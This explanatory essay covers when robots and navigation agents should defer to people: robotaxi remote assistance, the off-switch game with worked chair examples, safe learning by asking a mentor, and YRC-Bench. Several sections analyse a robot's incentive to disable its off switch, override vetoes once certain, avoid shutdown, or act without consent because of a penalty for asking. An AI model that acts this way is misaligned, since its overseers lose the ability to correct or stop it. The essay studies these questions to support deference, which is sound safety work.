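Every machine that asks for help needs a plan for when nobody answers. CoBot kept driving if its guesses about its location were spread out but agreed on the next move. It stopped to collect more wifi readings only when its guesses were spread out and disagreed on the next move. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, requires them to stay safe without a reply, for instance by pulling off the motorway. Zoox, a robotaxi company, can offer passengers fewer cars when its remote staff are overloaded, which stops new requests for help from piling up.

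Pulling over is a good plan when one vehicle needs help on a quiet road, but it is much less reliable in a traffic jam, where there may be no free space at the kerb. In San Francisco, many cars stayed where they were until someone replied. A robot can wait harmlessly in its owner's hallway, but a car stopped at a junction can block an ambulance. The plan should therefore depend on where the machine is, and a car that may have to wait several minutes should, if possible, look for somewhere safe to stop before requesting help.

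The order of replies matters too. In the 20-robot example, answering the most urgent question first could cut the wait of a robot blocking a fire engine from 19 minutes to zero, though the average wait would stay the same because every answer takes a minute. To do this, the company needs to know how each delay affects other people, and the robot may not detect that it is blocking anyone. Firefighters often know when a car is blocking them, so their calls should come before the cars' requests. A 2024 California law gave robotaxi companies until July 2026 to set up a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds.

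## What navigation shows about agents that should defer

When firefighters order a stalled robotaxi out of their way, it should obey because they have the right to decide where it goes, even if its own plan is good and it learns nothing new from the order. Most navigation agents, by contrast, turn to people because they lack a fact.

An agent defers when it leaves a decision to someone else. It may need to defer because it lacks information, ability or authority.

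| What the robot lacks | Example | What the person supplies | Would a more capable robot still need the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | It doesn't know which chair its owner means | A fact | Yes, if only the owner knows the fact |
| Ability | It can't open the door of the study | An action | No |
| Authority | It has found an old chair and could throw it out | A decision | Yes, even if it could predict the decision |

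A robot that asks only when it is unsure can handle missing information well and still ignore the limits of its authority. Wu and colleagues' benchmark of unanswerable questions gives a hint of this. Its questions about personal preference come closest to testing authority, because the answer is up to the person. All six models abstained less often on these than on questions that would require touching something. GPT-4o abstained on 10.9% of the preference questions and 55.2% of the touch questions.

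Nearly all navigation experiments test situations where the agent lacks information. For example, the oracle can tell the agent which chair is the target. Stopping at the wrong chair only wastes time, because the simulator resets the house for the next episode.

Fewer experiments involve agents that need help because they lack an ability. CoBot needed people to press lift buttons, and Sheng and colleagues' robot needed someone to open a door. Some tests that seem to be about missing information are partly about ability. For example, the kitchen agents of Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked whether an apple was in view, which an agent with better vision could have seen for itself. Navigation research hardly covers authority, so the best work on it is theoretical.

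### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed goal can't reach that goal once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a robot would do better to leave the switch alone.

In their game, the robot aims to do whatever is best for the person but doesn't know how much its plan is worth to them. It can carry out the plan without giving the person a chance to intervene, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

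Suppose the robot plans to throw out an old chair. The plan is worth 10 points if the owner wants to be rid of the chair, which is 80% likely, and −20 if the chair is an heirloom, which is 20% likely.

| The robot's choice | Unwanted chair (80%) | Heirloom (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw it out at once | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announce the plan and wait | 10 | 0 | 8 |

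Waiting is worth 8 points because a well-informed owner stops the robot only when the chair is an heirloom. That is 4 points more than the robot's next best choice. The general formula for this gain is

Δ = E[π(*U*) · *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Here *U* is what the plan is worth to the person, π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows a plan of that worth, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs. The formula gives the value of asking a question when one possible answer is the person's veto. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always makes the right choice, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either well or badly.

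Waiting helps only if the veto is informative. If the switch went off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 2 points, and the robot would do better to throw the chair out at once. A robot therefore has to treat its owner's veto as evidence about the plan, not as a random failure like a power cut.

The robot must also have some doubt. If it is wrongly certain that the chair is unwanted, it values acting and waiting at 10 points each, so it sees no gain from asking, and even a tiny penalty for delay would make it act. It would then earn 4 points on average instead of the 8 it could have earned by waiting.

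### When the person makes mistakes

One objection to deferring is that people often make the wrong choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

In the chair example, suppose the owner makes the right choice with probability *q*, whichever kind of chair it is. Waiting is then worth

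0.8 · *q* · 10 − 0.2 · (1 − *q*) · 20 = 12*q* − 4

This is more than 4 only if *q* is above two thirds. The table repeats the calculation for robots that are more confident that the chair is unwanted.

| Robot's confidence | Value of acting | Gain from a perfect veto | How often the owner must be right for waiting to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 4 | More than 67% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 1 | More than 90% |
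| 99% | 9.7 | 0.2 | More than 98% |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | Waiting never pays |

The more confident the robot is, the more reliable its owner has to be for the robot to defer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a similar result. If the person is imperfect, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty, though uncertainty alone isn't enough.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model an imperfect person who errs less often when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the plan's worth follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

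Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · *P*(overruled)

E[π′] measures how strongly the person's willingness to allow a plan rises with the plan's value, and *P*(overruled) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of an informative veto, which grows with the robot's doubt. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random.

The assumption about high stakes is optimistic. The remote worker wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals, even though a child's life could have depended on the answer.

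The usual reply is that the objection affects whom a robot should defer to, not whether it should defer. A builder can choose a competent adult, give them time to answer and show them what the robot sees. This works only if the robot also judges the person's competence accurately. A robot that underestimates its owner or overestimates itself will override correct vetoes.

A person can also reason perfectly but be badly informed. Suppose the robot has discovered that the chair's frame is rotten, but the owner thinks it is sound and would veto throwing it out. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) analyse such cases in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that when both sides follow the best joint strategy, the AI sometimes avoids being switched off, even if the person is perfectly rational.

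The robot could address this by telling the owner about the rot. More communication never lowers the result the two can expect together, but Garber and colleagues found that a limited amount can make the AI defer less often. A robot that can send its owner one short message won't necessarily leave more decisions to the owner than one that can send none.

### When the robot has no doubt left

A robot that learns from its owner's answers gradually becomes more certain of what the owner wants, so it has less reason to wait. In the game, a robot that is certain of the plan's worth gains nothing from letting its owner veto the plan, even if the owner always vetoes correctly, and it should override an owner who might be wrong.

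One reply is that a robot whose certainty is justified will do what its owner wants anyway. Another is that the robot and its owner may know different things about the world. Even a robot that knows exactly what its owner wants could be missing a fact that makes its plan disastrous. The owner might know, for instance, that a spare key is taped under the chair.

A builder could also keep the robot unsure on purpose, but this makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot did the most good when its doubt matched the evidence. Extra doubt made it more willing to wait but worse at picking a plan worth announcing, especially when it had more plans to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off as a fine balance between a robot that ignores its switch and one too hesitant to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and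 colleagues therefore recommend making a robot's doubt accurate.

The paper also acknowledges a gap in its model, which assumes that the owner's choice is the robot's only source of further information. If the robot could learn the owner's wishes another way, it might disable the switch first, find out what it needs to know and then decide.

Experiments with navigation agents suggest that an agent's certainty can be harmful. HAMT, a route-following network, made most of its errors with high confidence, and a mistaken robot can't distinguish false confidence from justified confidence. Uncertainty that matches an agent's actual chance of being wrong is a good aim, but builders can't yet rely on it.

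A simpler safeguard is a fixed rule, such as never throwing anything out without the owner's consent. The rule works however confident the robot is, though it leads to some unnecessary questions. It also reflects the owner's authority, which the game doesn't. In the game, the robot waits only because the veto might improve the outcome, so once it is sure, the owner's right to decide gives it no reason to wait.

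### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The off-switch game covers a single decision, but a household robot makes thousands, and a few of them could do permanent damage. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied how often such an agent has to ask for help. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error or a car crash.

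At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each step's score is the probability of getting through it without a catastrophe. The agent tries to maximise the product of these scores, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has an average score of 0.999, but only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe.

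The agent never sees its scores, because in real life nobody observes the probability of an accident that didn't happen. It learns only from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues want the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's as the number of steps grows, while the share of steps at which it asks approaches zero.

They assume that the mentor's advice carries over between similar situations. If *x* is the current situation and *x*′ an earlier one, then

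| safety of the right action in *x* − safety of using the advice from *x*′ | ≤ *L* · distance(*x*, *x*′)

where *L* is a constant. If the mentor has shown the robot how to carry one glass vase, the same grip should be nearly as safe for a similar vase.

This isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if its mentor never would. Their proof divides the situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so advice about one doesn't help with the others. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over enough steps a catastrophe becomes almost certain.

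The result becomes positive if the mentor's behaviour follows a rule from a family that is simple enough to learn. Technically, the family must have a finite Littlestone dimension, a standard measure of how hard a set of rules is to learn. A weaker condition, a finite VC dimension, is enough if the situations arise with some randomness instead of being picked by an opponent. The agent then works as follows:

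1. It keeps a list of rules that the mentor might be following, with a weight for each.
2. It asks the mentor at occasional random steps, and lowers the weights of rules that would have given a different answer.
3. At other steps, it picks a rule at random according to the weights and notes the action that the rule proposes.
4. It looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If it finds one, it acts. Otherwise it asks.

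The weights limit how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do, and the check for similar situations limits the harm each time it does.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) presents a later algorithm that needs fewer questions. For an agent that describes each situation with *n* numbers and takes *T* steps, the upper bound on the share of steps with a question shrinks roughly as *T* to the power −1/(4*n* + 2) for the original algorithm and −1/(2*n* + 2) for the later one. The table gives these bounds for a million steps, leaving out constant factors and logarithms.

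| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Original algorithm | Later algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

These are rough upper limits, so a real agent might ask less often. But a single camera image contains thousands of numbers, and with inputs that large, an agent could ask at almost every step and still meet the guarantee. The results show that an agent can in principle become both safe and self-sufficient, but not that it would do so within a robot's lifetime. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent recorded examples at the start, so it doesn't have to learn everything by asking.

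The 2025 paper also extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to doing the task well. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Many earlier methods measure only how well an agent does from wherever it has ended up. By that standard, a robot that threw out the heirloom and then tidied the room perfectly would receive no further penalty after its first mistake.

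Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a lot of computation, and it assumes that the agent fully observes its situation and perfectly measures how similar two situations are. AIUTA's vision model could mistake wood for metal with high confidence. A robot with that weakness might match a fragile wooden antique to a steel chair it has handled before, and go ahead without asking.

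### Handing over control in unfamiliar places

*YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests how well existing methods detect when an agent lacks the ability to handle a task. A novice program that has mastered its training tasks faces unfamiliar ones, with an expert program available to help. At every step, a separate rule decides which program acts. Unlike most navigators that ask for help, the novice can also take control back.

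The rule has to work without practice, because the expert is absent during training. Each step under the expert's control is penalised, so the reward at step *t* is

*r*ₜ = *R*ₜ − α · *R̄*

where *R*ₜ is the ordinary reward, *R̄* is the expert's average reward per step, and α is a price between 0 and 1. At a price of 1, a novice that always hands over control earns about nothing. The benchmark scores each method over a range of prices, so its ranking doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice.

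An early version of the study, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), compared 23 methods in 19 environments. Three involve moving through a grid of rooms, 11 are video games and five are tasks for a robot arm. The main kinds of method were:

- fixed rules, such as always using the expert, never using it, or tossing a coin;
- handing over at random with a tuned probability;
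- handing over when the novice's confidence in its action falls below a threshold;
- handing over when a detector, trained on the novice's familiar tasks, finds the situation unusual.

Every method except the fixed rules needs tuning, which is difficult without an expert or any unfamiliar tasks. Danesh and colleagues worked around this by training a deliberately weak novice on a few of the training tasks and using the real novice as its expert. They then chose the threshold that worked best for this pair. Methods tuned this way performed best in 14 of the 19 environments.

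No method came top in more than three environments. Handing over at random, with a tuned probability, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, so their timing helped little there. Confidence thresholds clearly beat the detector of unusual situations in 10 environments. This is a problem for Plaut and colleagues' approach, which depends on recognising unfamiliar situations.

Danesh and colleagues also trained a neural network to decide when to hand over control, with full access to the expert and the test tasks. This would be cheating in a real test, but it gives an idea of what is possible. The network did much better than the best ordinary method in 10 environments, so there was plenty of room to improve. Replacing the improvised tuning with perfect tuning made little difference in most environments. The main problem was therefore that the ordinary methods were too simple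 to express a good rule.

The same experiments suggest why. In 15 environments, the networks that decided when to hand over did better if they received direct observations of the environment, not just the novice's internal signals and probabilities. Training a program only to act alone doesn't seem to give it internal signals that can readily be used to predict when it will fail.

The results probably overstate how well the tuning method works, because Danesh and colleagues left out environments where they couldn't build a suitable weak novice. The experts were also programs with prior knowledge of the test tasks, so the benchmark can't be used to study what happens when the expert is mistaken or slow.

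### Lessons that carry over

Builders of other agents can adopt three practices from navigation with some confidence. One is to penalize the agent for each question. Chi and colleagues' navigator asked at every step under one badly chosen reward. YRC-Bench needs a penalty for using its expert for the same reason, since without one the expert should always be in control. Scoring an agent under several penalty sizes, as Danesh and colleagues do, is better than fixing one.

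Another is to test the agent with its questions switched off, and again with all the information supplied. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) made the second comparison with coding agents in *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Leading models solved 75–89% of tasks with full information but only 4–24% when they had to notice for themselves that something was missing. The models could do the work but failed to recognise the gap, much as smaller models in QAsk-Nav decided about a picture when they should have asked.

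Builders should also look for confident errors, because methods that rely on the agent's doubt can't catch them. They can count the failures in which the agent never asked for help, and check whether it reports problems it has run into.

### What navigation hasn't tested

Navigation experiments offer little evidence on mistakes that can't be undone. An agent has to foresee such a mistake to defer before making it. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 64 benchmarks for agents that use computers or robot bodies. Only five explicitly test whether an agent can anticipate the effects of its actions, and only three test whether it can verify the outcome. The rest mostly measure whether it can carry out the action.

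The experiments also provide little evidence about agents that know more than their helpers. The oracle nearly always has the fact that the navigator lacks, so deferring to it is wise. The navigators had no off switch to disable, and their only gain from keeping a person out of a decision was avoiding the penalty for asking a question.

That penalty could do harm when a question is about authority. Suppose entering the study uninvited has the same payoffs as throwing out the chair, and the robot is 99% sure that its owner would agree. Asking would gain it 0.2 points. If the penalty for asking is 1 point, the robot goes in without asking, and it would score better on an ordinary success rate because it saved time. The owner might have said yes and still object to not being asked. A penalty suits questions about facts, but a robot that weighs consent against a penalty will sometimes act without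 consent.

A test of whether a robot defers to authority would need a different score. The robot might know which chair to remove and how to reach it but lack permission, and the owner might take an hour to reply. It would pass if it left the chair in place until the owner answered, and fail if it threw the chair out before then, even if the owner did want it gone.
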